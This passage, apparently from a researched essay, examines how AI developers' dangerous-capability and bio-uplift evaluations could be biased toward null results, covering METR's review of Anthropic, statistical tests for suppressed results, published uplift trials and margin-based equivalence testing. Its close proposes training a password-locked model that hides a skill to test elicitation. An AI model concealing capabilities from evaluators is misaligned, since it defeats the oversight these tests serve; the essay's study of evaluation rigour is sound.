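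The estimate also depends on other choices. METR's own figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer who wanted a figure below 2, or a critic who wanted one above it, could get it using only defensible choices.

One day after the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic announced in the amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, since the one in the card was about a single model and the one in the prospectus was about where the research is heading. A threshold that includes expectations is also sensible, because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to identify a significant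 acceleration until afterwards.

Mowshowitz calls it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep the estimate below 2. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. This difference is a reason to ask which version a verdict refers to, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose. Anthropic would also have gained very little from doing so if it planned to announce the next day that the threshold had been crossed.

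### Results that stay private

A developer can avoid all of these arguments by not publishing the result. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, reportedly mentions an uplift trial with novices but gives no results or numbers. Without a description of the design, readers can't be sure that the trial was randomised. They also can't infer from the omission which way the result went. The omission is more troubling than it would be for most models because Meta released Llama 4's weights.

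METR, an outside evaluator, saw private evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the announcement in the prospectus depends on. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described the important gaps in a table.

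In a public reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement, in which he also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The security argument is serious, because faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers METR was assessing. It is strongest for research methods and training details, and weaker for a single estimate such as 1.97, from which a rival could learn very little about how to go faster.

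METR's review also provides a rare direct comparison between a published and an unpublished version of the same safety claim, and the published version looked more reassuring. One comparison can't show that redaction generally has this effect, but commercial secrecy and the wish to appear below a threshold can easily lead a developer to make the same deletions.

### Precautionary classifications

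Developers sometimes report that a model has crossed a threshold, which is evidence against the idea that they always arrange a null result. In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because the model might have dangerous biological capabilities, though it didn't claim to have proved this. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its framework.

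Some of these decisions cost money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers. The company also told the newspaper that it had tested the latest models for longer and with more types of evaluation, even though it was about to sell shares to the public.

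A developer that classifies a model at a given level as a precaution has already accepted that level's safeguards, so it no longer has an incentive to find a null result there. The incentive moves to the next level up. Anthropic concedes CB-1 but has to argue that its models are below CB-2, and the CB-2 verdict now depends on expert judgement. The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Anthropic still sells Opus 5.5 with biological safeguards, and after announcing that it had met the research threshold, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications". If crossing a threshold changes little, a developer has less reason to avoid it. Stein-Perlman suspects that test results rarely affect companies' decisions much anyway.

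Some critics suspect the opposite bias, that developers exaggerate danger as advertising. The suspicion is reasonable for a prospectus, where investors can read a warning that AI is accelerating the company's research as a sign that its products may soon improve faster. But a company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, which is reason enough to include it.

Some evidence suggests that the speed-up itself may be too high. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in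 which case part of the acceleration is only a correction.

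## Reversing the forensic tests

Statisticians have several tools for finding bias in published results without seeing the unpublished ones. Researchers mostly use them to look for too many significant results. To detect a preference for null results, an analyst has to reverse them and look for too few significant results, or too many that just miss significance. The reversal is usually easy, but the tools need far more published results than AI developers provide, and weak tests can hide almost any amount of suppression.

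### Counting p-values near 0.05

If researchers adjust their data until p falls just below 0.05, p-values should pile up there. The simplest check compares two narrow intervals of equal width, one on each side of 0.05, which should contain about the same number of p-values without p-hacking. Chuard and colleagues describe a variant that compares the interval from 0.045 to 0.050 with the one from 0.040 to 0.045. Both contain only significant results, so a preference for publishing significant results can't distort the count.

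The reversed check compares two intervals above 0.05, because deleting significant results leaves that region unchanged. If the two intervals contain n p-values between them, and k of these fall in the interval next to 0.05, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) × 0.5ⁿ, summed from j = k to n.

If 15 of 20 p-values fall next to the threshold, this gives 0.021.

The check fails when an adjustment raises p too far. In the invented test with 40 volunteers, failing two borderline plans from the model group instead of one would raise p from 0.048 to 0.18, above both intervals the ecologists compared (0.05 to 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.15).

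Real effects can also cause a false alarm, since they make small p-values more common than large ones. If every test has 50% power, 62% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.15 fall in the lower half of that range without any reverse p-hacking. Narrowing the range to between 0.05 and 0.06 reduces this share to 52%, but few results fall in the narrower range. An analyst would need more than 500 tests to get 20 such p-values, or about 2,000 if the effects are all zero.

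### The p-curve

A p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. It is flat if there is no effect, and a real effect concentrates the values near zero. P-hacking instead adds values just below 0.05. Chuard and colleagues note that the hacking has to be extreme to outweigh a real effect.

To reverse the p-curve, an analyst keeps only the nonsignificant p-values. If there is no effect, these spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, so the rescaled value

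q = (p − 0.05)/0.95

spreads evenly between 0 and 1. Fisher's method then combines k independent results by comparing −2 Σ ln qᵢ with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. In the example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies with p = 0.10 had a combined p-value of 0.01. The rescaled version gives 0.001, because 0.10 is close to the bottom of the range that remains once significant results are excluded. The calculation is valid whether or not anyone suppressed those results.

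However, the reversed p-curve can't separate reverse p-hacking from honest, underpowered research. A p-value just above 0.05 can come from a test that narrowly missed a real effect, or from a significant result that someone adjusted until it was no longer significant. Such p-values are a reason to doubt a claim that the model provides no uplift, but they aren't evidence of misconduct. The method also needs exact p-values, so it can't be applied to results reported only as "not significant".

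### Fewer significant results than expected

In 2007, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed a test that compares the number of significant results in a set of studies with the number that their power predicts. If study i has power πᵢ, the expected number is E = Σπᵢ. With O significant results among n studies, the test statistic is

A = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E),

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A large value with O above E suggests that null results are missing or that researchers have p-hacked. In the reversed test, the warning sign is an O well below E.

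Suppose developers publish 20 independent tests, each with 50% power to detect a particular uplift, and three are significant. The expected number is ten, and A is 9.8 (p = 0.002). With so few tests an exact calculation is better, and the probability of three or fewer significant results is

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140)/2²⁰ = 0.0013.

If each test had only 10% power, we would expect two significant results, so three would be unremarkable. There would be a 12% chance of getting none.

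(When power differs between tests, using the average in the binomial formula slightly overstates the p-value for a large shortage, so it errs on the side of caution.)

The calculation depends on the true effect size, which analysts usually estimate by pooling the published studies. If developers have removed significant results, the pooled estimate is too low. The expected number of significant results is then also too low, which makes the shortage look smaller than it is. An effect size taken from independent research is better.

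Even then, a shortage of significant results has an innocent explanation. If each of 20 tests had a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of the pass rate, about ten should be significant if the model does double it. If only three are, the model may not double the pass rate. A developer will naturally prefer that explanation, and it may be right.

### When nothing is significant

A valid two-sided test at the 5% level comes out significant at least about 5% of the time, whatever the size of the true effect. A one-sided test for uplift can fall below that rate if the model makes people worse at the task. Researchers used the 5% rate to find missing baseline tests in ecology and medicine. If the published results contain too few significant tests even for a model that has no effect, a small true effect can't be the reason.

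But the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a developer suppresses every significant result and the model truly has no effect. The probability that n honestly reported tests would all be nonsignificant is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when

n > ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4,

so the developer would have to publish 59 independent null results before the shortfall reached significance. It would have to run about 62 tests to get them. System cards rarely contain that many p-values. If a card reports five nulls, complete suppression makes that outcome only 1.3 times as likely as honest reporting does.

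If the developer hides only half of its significant results, outsiders need around 400 published tests for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. Tests that use the same volunteers or similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

The table shows how much easier detection becomes when the tests have more power. The last column gives the number of published tests at which finding no significant results would itself be statistically significant.

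| Power of each test | Significant results expected in 20 tests | Chance of three or fewer | Nulls needed with no significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no effect) | 1 | 98% | 59 |
| 10% | 2 | 87% | 29 |
| 20% | 4 | 41% | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 16 | Below 0.01% | 2 |

Suppression of significant results is harder to detect when tests have low power. A developer that runs 20 tests with 10% power gets about two significant results. If it deletes both, it reports 18 nulls. An honest developer that ran 18 such tests would get 18 nulls 15% of the time. With 80% power, the developer would have to delete about 16 results, leaving four nulls. An honest developer that ran four such tests would get four nulls only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴).

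A reader should check the design before analyzing the p-values. The sample size, refusal rate, token budget and comparison group determine how many significant results to expect. If the tests were too weak to detect an important uplift, a forensic test that finds no sign of reverse p-hacking is not reassuring, because the developer may have had no significant results to hide.

### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true effect, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak effects go unpublished, one side of the wide end is missing. Egger's test measures this with the regression

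yᵢ/sᵢ = a + b/sᵢ,

where yᵢ is the estimate from study i and sᵢ is its standard error. The slope b estimates the effect, and an intercept a different from zero indicates asymmetry. When null results are missing, a is usually positive. In the reversed case, the missing studies are small ones that found a large uplift, and a is negative.

Suppose a model raises scores by 0.5 standard deviations. A trial with 25 people per group will find a significant improvement about 55% of the time in a one-sided test. If developers publish only the nonsignificant trials of that size, the published trials will report an average improvement of about 0.25 standard deviations, half the true figure. A trial with 400 people per group would show the discrepancy, but its result would almost always be significant, so developers who suppressed every significant result would leave almost no large trials to compare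 with the small ones.

If the model has no effect, suppressing every result that shows significant uplift lowers the average published estimate by only 0.11 standard errors, which is too small to see in any realistic funnel plot.

Funnel plots also need a reasonable number of studies. *Energy-dense versus routine enteral nutrition in critically ill patients*, a medical meta-analysis, omitted the plot because none of its combined results included more than ten studies. *Comparison of probiotics to lactulose for minimal hepatic encephalopathy* ran Egger's test and got p = 0.162, but warns that the test had too little power to exclude publication bias. This caution is right because a null result from a test of bias can be as uninformative as any other null result.

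Small and large uplift trials also differ for reasons other than bias. A small trial may use experts and a large one novices, or the two may use models released two years apart. Any of these differences could cause asymmetry.

### Selection models

Selection models estimate how the chance of publication depends on the result. Saracini and Held (2024), in *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis*, give the general form. If f(y; θ) is the distribution of estimates before selection, with true effect θ, and w(y) is the probability that researchers publish an estimate y, then published estimates follow

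f(y; θ) × w(y) / ∫ f(y; θ) × w(y) dy.

Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea developed versions in which w changes in steps at particular p-values, such as 0.05. Usually the model gives significant results a higher chance of publication. Saracini and Held note that significant results about harms are expected to have a lower chance, because a small p-value would indicate harm.

The simplest reversed model sets w to 1 for nonsignificant results and to ω for significant ones. If ω is 0.2, a significant result is one-fifth as likely to appear as a nonsignificant one. With tests of power π, the expected share of published results that are significant is

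s = ωπ/(ωπ + 1 − π), which gives ω = s(1 − π)/[π(1 − s)].

In the example with three significant results out of 20, s is 0.15. If power is 50%, ω is about 0.18, so significant results look heavily suppressed. If power is 10%, ω is about 1.6, so developers seem to prefer significant results. The same 20 results can therefore support either conclusion, depending on the assumed power of the tests.

Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy showed how to separate true effects from selection, using either replications or the variation between studies of different precision. A real effect changes the distribution of results smoothly, so a sudden drop in results just past the significance threshold probably reflects selection or reverse p-hacking. Like the simple count of p-values, detecting this drop requires many results near the threshold.

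The probability of publication may also change gradually. Saracini and Held describe a function that falls as p rises above 0.05. For a bias toward null results, the relative probability of publishing a significant result would instead be w = (p/0.05)^β, with β above zero. If β is 1, a result with p = 0.01 is one-fifth as likely to be published as a nonsignificant result, and one with p = 0.04 is four-fifths as likely. This seems realistic for a developer that tolerates borderline warnings but not strong ones.

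A model that uses the wrong function can perform badly. *Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* (2020) simulated several kinds of selection and applied the statistician John Copas's model for unpublished studies. The model did best when the simulation used his own selection mechanism. When selection depended directly on the effect divided by its standard error, the model seemed "to fail completely", especially if the true effects differed between studies. This is close to the selection one would suspect in safety reports, because that ratio also determines the p-value.

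### Unreported harms

Copas later helped develop a different model, for cases where a study exists but doesn't report a particular harm. It suits AI developers' reports better than the other tools because it uses what outsiders know about the missing test.

Copas, Marson and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based sensitivity analysis for outcome reporting bias in the meta analysis*, combine the reported studies into an estimate θ̂ with standard error s, where a positive value means that the treatment increases the harm. Assessors then decide which of the other studies probably measured the harm and left it out because it was unfavorable. The model assumes that each of these "high risk" studies observed an increase, though not necessarily a significant one. The log-likelihood of a true effect θ is

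L(θ) = −(θ − θ̂)²/(2s²) + Σ ln Φ(θ/σᵢ),

where the sum covers the high-risk studies and σᵢ is the standard error of study i, which the analyst estimates from its sample size. Φ(θ/σᵢ) is the probability that the study would observe an increase. The adjusted estimate is the value of θ that maximizes L, and it is usually higher than θ̂. For benefits, Copas and colleagues instead assume that the missing results were nonsignificant, which pulls the estimate toward zero.

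Copas and colleagues applied the model to 12 studies of the epilepsy drug topiramate. Of 12 harms, two became significant after the adjustment, and for five the original estimate had been at least 10% too low. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of nausea and vomiting, for which the relative risk rose from 1.50 (interval 0.71 to 3.15) to 1.90 (1.08 to 3.59). The paper labels these as 95% intervals, but Copas and colleagues used 99% intervals for harms, so the label may be a mistake.

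Kirkham and colleagues' classification of missing results is useful by itself. They rate a study as having a high risk of bias if it reports only "P>0.05" for a harm, or if it clearly measured the harm but gives no result. By that standard, a system card that says "no significant uplift" without any numbers has a high risk of bias, and so does the novice trial that Meta reportedly mentioned in its Llama 4 card without giving results.

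Suppose published trials give a combined uplift of 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.39. System cards mention two more trials, with 25 people per group, but don't report their results. If assessors classify both as high risk, adjusting for them raises the estimate to 0.17, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The change is modest and the result is still nonsignificant, but readers can see how much the missing trials might matter.

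The model assumes that suppression occurred, so it doesn't test whether it did. In simulations, the adjusted estimates were more accurate overall for all 14 outcomes in the epilepsy review, but the simulated researchers suppressed results in exactly the way the model assumes. An assessor who distrusts AI companies could classify every missing result as high risk, which would raise the estimate. Kirkham and colleagues recommend that at least two people classify the studies independently, but this helps only if they don't share that distrust.

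### The published uplift trials

Six trials in which people worked with or without AI models show how little there is for these tools to analyze.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Their harmless task was to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* and make the bacteria produce a protein. Five used only the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI provided technical help and access to its models.

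Three people finished within two attempts using the internet alone, and four finished using the model. On the first attempt, the counts were one and three. Counting only people whose protein was confirmed by a laboratory test, they were two and three. People did better with the model on all three measures, but no difference was close to significant. Because three people in the internet group finished, the difference in completion wouldn't have been significant even if all five people with the model had finished (one-sided p = 0.22). The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which probably made it easier to succeed without the model.

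Romero-Severson and colleagues state that their pilot was underpowered, and they argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies because people and settings vary too much. They recommend detailed observation instead, which helped them notice that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that didn't exist. They then switched to o1. But a decision about a capability threshold needs an estimate of how much the model helps, and a developer could use the same argument to excuse a trial that is too small to detect an effect.

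Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for the data and evaluation company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some for up to 13 hours, with either the internet alone or several leading models from 2025. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with the models. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them, while experts without the models scored 22.2%.

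The abstract says novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high, which is still a large uplift. The sample is also smaller than it looks. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, which make up six of the eight sets, and they alternated between working with and without the models. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. All the participants knew whether they had a model, and a few found some of the questions online.

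On one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, people with the models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a nonsignificant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models helped less because everyone received the key research paper in advance. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. With about 15 people on this task, the minimum detectable effect was at least 1.3 standard deviations. A developer that ran only this task could have honestly reported no significant uplift from models that helped a great deal on the other seven.

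The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. More skilled users might therefore have gained more.

| Trial | Run by | Size and task | Result with and without the model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | RAND | 12 teams, written plans | 3.30 and 3.52 points out of 9 | Difference of −1.2 to +0.8 points |
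| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Developer | 100 people, written tasks | Gain of 0.88 points out of 10 for experts, 0.25 for students | Nonsignificant after correction |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Los Alamos | 10 people, laboratory | 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 finished | Difference of about −31 to +60 percentage points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 people, computer tasks | About 17% and 5% correct | Odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |
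| Hong and colleagues | Active Site | 153 people, laboratory | 5.2% and 6.6% finished | Risk ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Developer | 33 biologists, written plans | Scores of 0.64 and 0.37 | Significant, so excludes zero |

(The Los Alamos interval is calculated from the published counts.)

### Whether the trials show a pattern

One of the two developer trials found significant uplift, as did one of the four independent trials. The higher rate among developers is the opposite of what one would expect if they preferred null results, but six trials are far too few to support a conclusion. Even if both significant results had come from developers, the most extreme split possible, an exact test would have given p = 0.067, so this comparison couldn't have reached significance in that direction.

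The reversed excess-significance test doesn't help either. The trial with 153 novices had roughly 25% power to detect a doubling of the success rate. If each of the four nonsignificant trials had 25% power, all four would come out null 32% of the time even if the models helped.

Differences between the trials explain the results at least as well as who ran them. Neither laboratory trial found significant uplift, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. Of the four trials of written or computer work, those by RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023 and found no significant uplift, while those with models from 2025 and 2026 found significant uplift. Better models are a plausible reason, though the later trials also had different tasks and participants. The models in RAND's trial often refused to help, whereas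 90% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study reported no difficulty with safeguards.

This list of six is also incomplete. It omits Amazon's study and earlier trials, mentioned by Zhang and colleagues, in which Anthropic found notable uplift among novices planning to acquire bioweapons. Nobody outside the companies knows how many trials they have run, so outsiders can't calculate what share they publish.

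An analyst would need at least ten trials each from developers and independent researchers, preferably with similar tasks and models, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in null results as large as the one in the phone radiation studies (67% against 18%).

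## Requiring proof that an effect is small

With so few published trials, outsiders are unlikely to detect suppressed results. A better remedy is to change what the developer has to prove. An ordinary significance test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is a danger, while an equivalence test puts it on the developer. The developer sets a margin in advance, the smallest uplift that would matter, and can claim safety only if the data show that the true uplift is below it. A small or noisy study then usually fails, because it can't rule out a large effect.

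### Two one-sided tests

Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, set out the standard procedure in 1987. If Δ is the true difference between two groups and m is the margin, the researcher has to reject two hypotheses:

Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m.

Each test is one-sided at the 5% level, and the researcher can claim equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side. The risk of a false claim is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

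In a safety test, it doesn't matter if the model makes attackers less capable. The developer therefore only needs to reject Δ ≥ m, which statisticians call a noninferiority test. It passes if

d + 1.645 × SE < m,

where d is the observed uplift and SE is its standard error. The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound.

In the invented test with 40 volunteers, d is 20 percentage points and SE is about 14, so the upper bound is 43 points, and the developer could claim only that the uplift is below that. Even if four people had passed in each group, making d zero, the bound would be 21 points. To have a 95% chance of showing that a useless model adds less than 10 points, the developer would need about 350 people per group.

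Schuirmann compared his procedure, two one-sided tests, with the older "power approach", which accepted two drugs as equivalent if their difference was nonsignificant and the study had 80% power to detect a 20% difference. Under that rule, two drugs could fail in a very precise study because a trivial difference of 3% was significant. With two one-sided tests, more precision always makes a truly equivalent product more likely to pass.

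The table shows how the change affects a developer's incentives. It assumes that the model provides some uplift, but less than the margin.

| Change to the study | Chance of "no significant uplift" | Chance of passing a margin test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer volunteers | Rises | Falls |
| Noisier grading | Rises | Falls |
| Stricter correction for multiple tests | Rises | Falls |
| Model refuses or lacks tools | Rises | Rises |
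| Control group secretly uses AI | Rises | Rises |

If the true uplift is at or above the margin, a valid test passes at most 5% of the time, however small the study is. But the last two rows make the test invalid because they bias the estimate.

The dispute over corrections for multiple tests also mostly disappears. If a developer claims that uplift is below the margin on all five tasks, it can test each task at the 5% level without a correction. If the claim is false, uplift on at least one task exceeds the margin, and that task has at most a 5% chance of passing.

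### Generic drugs and diabetes drugs

A company that wants to sell a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials. It usually gives both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks. For each measure, the FDA requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original to lie between 80% and 125%. (The limits are symmetrical for ratios, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.)

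Suppose the observed ratio is 95% with an interval from 78% to 115%. The difference is not significant, but the generic fails. If the company tests four times as many volunteers and gets the same ratio, the interval shrinks to about 86% to 105% and the generic passes. A product with a true ratio of 80% would pass at most 5% of the time, although people sometimes read the rule as permission to sell a drug that is 20% weaker.

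The FDA applied the one-sided version to diabetes drugs after a 2007 analysis linked one of them, rosiglitazone, to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. Its 2008 guidance set two margins for the ratio of cardiovascular risk on a new drug to risk on the comparison treatment. Before approval, the upper bound of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8.

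If a drug has no effect on risk and the groups are equally large, the number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths needed for 90% power is approximately

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)²/(ln m)².

This gives about 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and about 611 for 1.3. A company can't avoid the requirement by running a short trial with few events, as it could with an ordinary test.

The large trials that followed didn't find that the newer drugs raised the risk of heart attack or stroke, and some found that the drugs lowered it. In 2020, the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a draft without the margins. The draft asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, including 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. This approach is cheaper, but it moves back toward requiring a study of a certain size rather than proof that the risk is below a limit.

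The diabetes trials also show that a margin test can miss harms outside the outcome it measures. In a trial of saxagliptin with more than 16,000 patients, the risk ratio for the main outcome was 1.00, with an upper bound of 1.12, well inside the FDA's margin. But 27% more patients on the drug went to hospital with heart failure, which was not part of that outcome.

### Heart rhythm and modified crops

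Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, and this can trigger a fatal irregular heartbeat. In 2005, drug regulators and companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on ICH E14, a guideline for testing drugs for this effect. A study counts as negative if the one-sided 95% upper bound for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. The guideline also asks for a positive control that lengthens the interval by about 5 milliseconds, which is roughly where regulators become concerned.

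Choosing such a small effect avoids the problem critics saw in Tyl's mouse study of bisphenol A. A 2015 revision lets researchers omit the positive control if they test the new drug at concentrations far above those patients will have. The closest AI equivalent would be a test with much stronger elicitation than any expected attacker could manage.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses equivalence tests when companies apply to sell genetically modified crops. Its 2010 guidance, which an EU regulation made largely compulsory in 2013, specifies field trials at eight or more sites with at least four replicates each. The company grows the modified crop next to its conventional counterpart and several commercial varieties, with at least six varieties across all sites. For each measured property, such as protein content, it then tests whether the modified crop differs from the counterpart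 and whether it falls within the range of the commercial varieties.

EFSA's equivalence test can clearly show equivalence, clearly show non-equivalence, or give one of two results in between. A noisy trial therefore tends to produce an inconclusive result instead of a reassuring one. This is an improvement on the US experiments Marvier reviewed, although those tested effects on animals, while EFSA's test examines the plant itself.

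EFSA bases its margin on natural variation among commercial varieties instead of a judgement about harm, so a company can widen the margin by picking varieties that differ greatly. The modified crop then passes more easily, although EFSA does review the choice of varieties. The same problem would arise if AI developers defined acceptable uplift by the spread among models already on the market.

### A margin for the novice trial

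Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit from AI models, but their Bayesian estimate of a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62) can also be used in a margin test. The interval excludes a fivefold uplift on that measure but not a twofold one, so the result would support a claim of safety if the developer's margin were five, but not if it were two.

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, so its upper end is stricter than a one-sided 95% bound. If the estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the one-sided bound would be about 2.4, which still doesn't exclude a doubling, and the chance that the true ratio is above two would be about 13%.

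The primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, has the same upper limit of 2.62 and a lower limit of 0.24. The Bayesian model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. All three results therefore rule out a fivefold uplift but leave a doubling possible. They apply only to models from mid-2025 and to novices working alone for eight weeks. Anyone choosing a margin for this trial now would already know whether the trial would pass it.

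Results on single tasks can be less reassuring. On cell culture, the success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with the models, and the one-sided upper bound is about 26 points. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, the difference was 17 points and the bound is about 30. The first comparison counts everyone who dropped out as a failure. This is cautious when a researcher wants to prove that something works, but it can favor the developer in a margin test, because counting dropouts as failures in both groups makes the groups look more alike. A developer should report both analyses, as Hong and colleagues did.

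### Planning for the smallest effect of concern

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend a sample large enough to give at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern at the 5% significance level. They also recommend reporting effect sizes, confidence intervals, and both raw and corrected p-values. Before claiming safety from a nonsignificant result, they say, researchers should run an equivalence test with limits fixed in advance.

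They also recommend preregistration, which would stop a developer from quietly changing the margin after seeing the results. Because the plans for such a study may be dangerous to publish, they propose that national AI safety institutes keep them in a restricted repository and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins.

These are sound recommendations, but their example of a smallest effect of concern is a fivefold uplift, which seems far too high. The highest ratio in their own table of published studies is 2.5, for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stronger safeguards as a precaution. With a fivefold margin, a precise enough trial would have classified that model's uplift as too small to matter.

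The margin also largely determines how many people a trial needs. The table gives the approximate number per group for a 95% chance of passing a one-sided test, if 6.6% succeed with the internet alone, as in the novice trial.

| Margin | Model has no effect | Model multiplies success by 1.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 120 | 160 |
| Threefold | 250 | 460 |
| Twofold | 640 | 2,200 |

A developer who can't recruit 2,200 people per group can make the task easier instead. If 20% of people succeed without a model, about 180 people per group are enough to rule out a doubling when the model has no effect. Comparing average scores usually takes fewer people than comparing pass rates, if the developer can say what difference in scores would be dangerous.

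Vaccaro and colleagues prefer ratios because they are easy to understand and compare across tasks. But if nobody succeeds without the model, any success with it makes the ratio infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. A difference in percentage points can make a large relative increase look small. If a model raises success from 1% to 4%, the difference is only three points, but the ratio is four. A developer could therefore choose whichever scale makes its model look safer, unless it has to name the scale along with the margin.

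### How a developer could still pass unfairly

The simplest way to pass is to set a generous margin. In drug approval, the regulator chooses the margin and applies it to every company. An AI developer that picks its own margin, even before the trial, can choose one its model will probably pass. The developer should therefore have to justify the margin in terms of harm, for instance by estimating how many more people could complete an attack, and someone outside the company should approve it.

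A developer could also repeat the trial until it passes. If the true uplift is exactly at the margin, each trial has a 5% chance of a false pass, so 14 independent trials have about a 51% chance of producing at least one. Preregistration helps only if the developer must also register and report the trials that fail. Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered 16 uplift studies, three of which were not expected to appear publicly, for proprietary or security reasons. Public readers couldn't count any failures among those three, though this doesn't show that the results were unwelcome.

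Weak elicitation is harder to prevent. In the earlier example, a trial of 2,000 people used a model that refused 90% of the time, and the interval's upper limit was six points although the true uplift was 20. With a margin of ten points, that trial would easily pass, even though its conclusion is wrong. After a null result from an ordinary test, a reader might at least wonder whether the study was too small, but this trial's large sample and narrow interval would remove that doubt.

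A harmless stand-in for the dangerous task can mislead in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that uplift on a stand-in predicts uplift on related tasks. In the main text, they suggest that uplift on the stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variation, but in the appendix they set the minimum correlation at 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%. Under the weaker standard, a small uplift on the stand-in would be very weak evidence about uplift on the dangerous task.

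### Positive controls for AI tests

In an uplift trial, the positive control could be a third group that gets help known to work, such as a written protocol or advice from an experienced technician. That help should produce about the smallest uplift that would be a concern. If this group does no better than the internet-only group, the trial can't support a claim that the model is harmless.

This would have been useful in the novice trial, where only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks. Without such a group, readers can't tell how much even good advice would have helped beginners in eight weeks. The transcripts suggest the models' answers were part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning.

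Helping the third group tests the tasks and the scoring, but not the elicitation. To test the elicitation, the developer needs a model that has the dangerous skill or a harmless equivalent. The developer could, for example, train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then ask an evaluation team that doesn't know the password to elicit the skill. If the team can't, then its failure to find the skill in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

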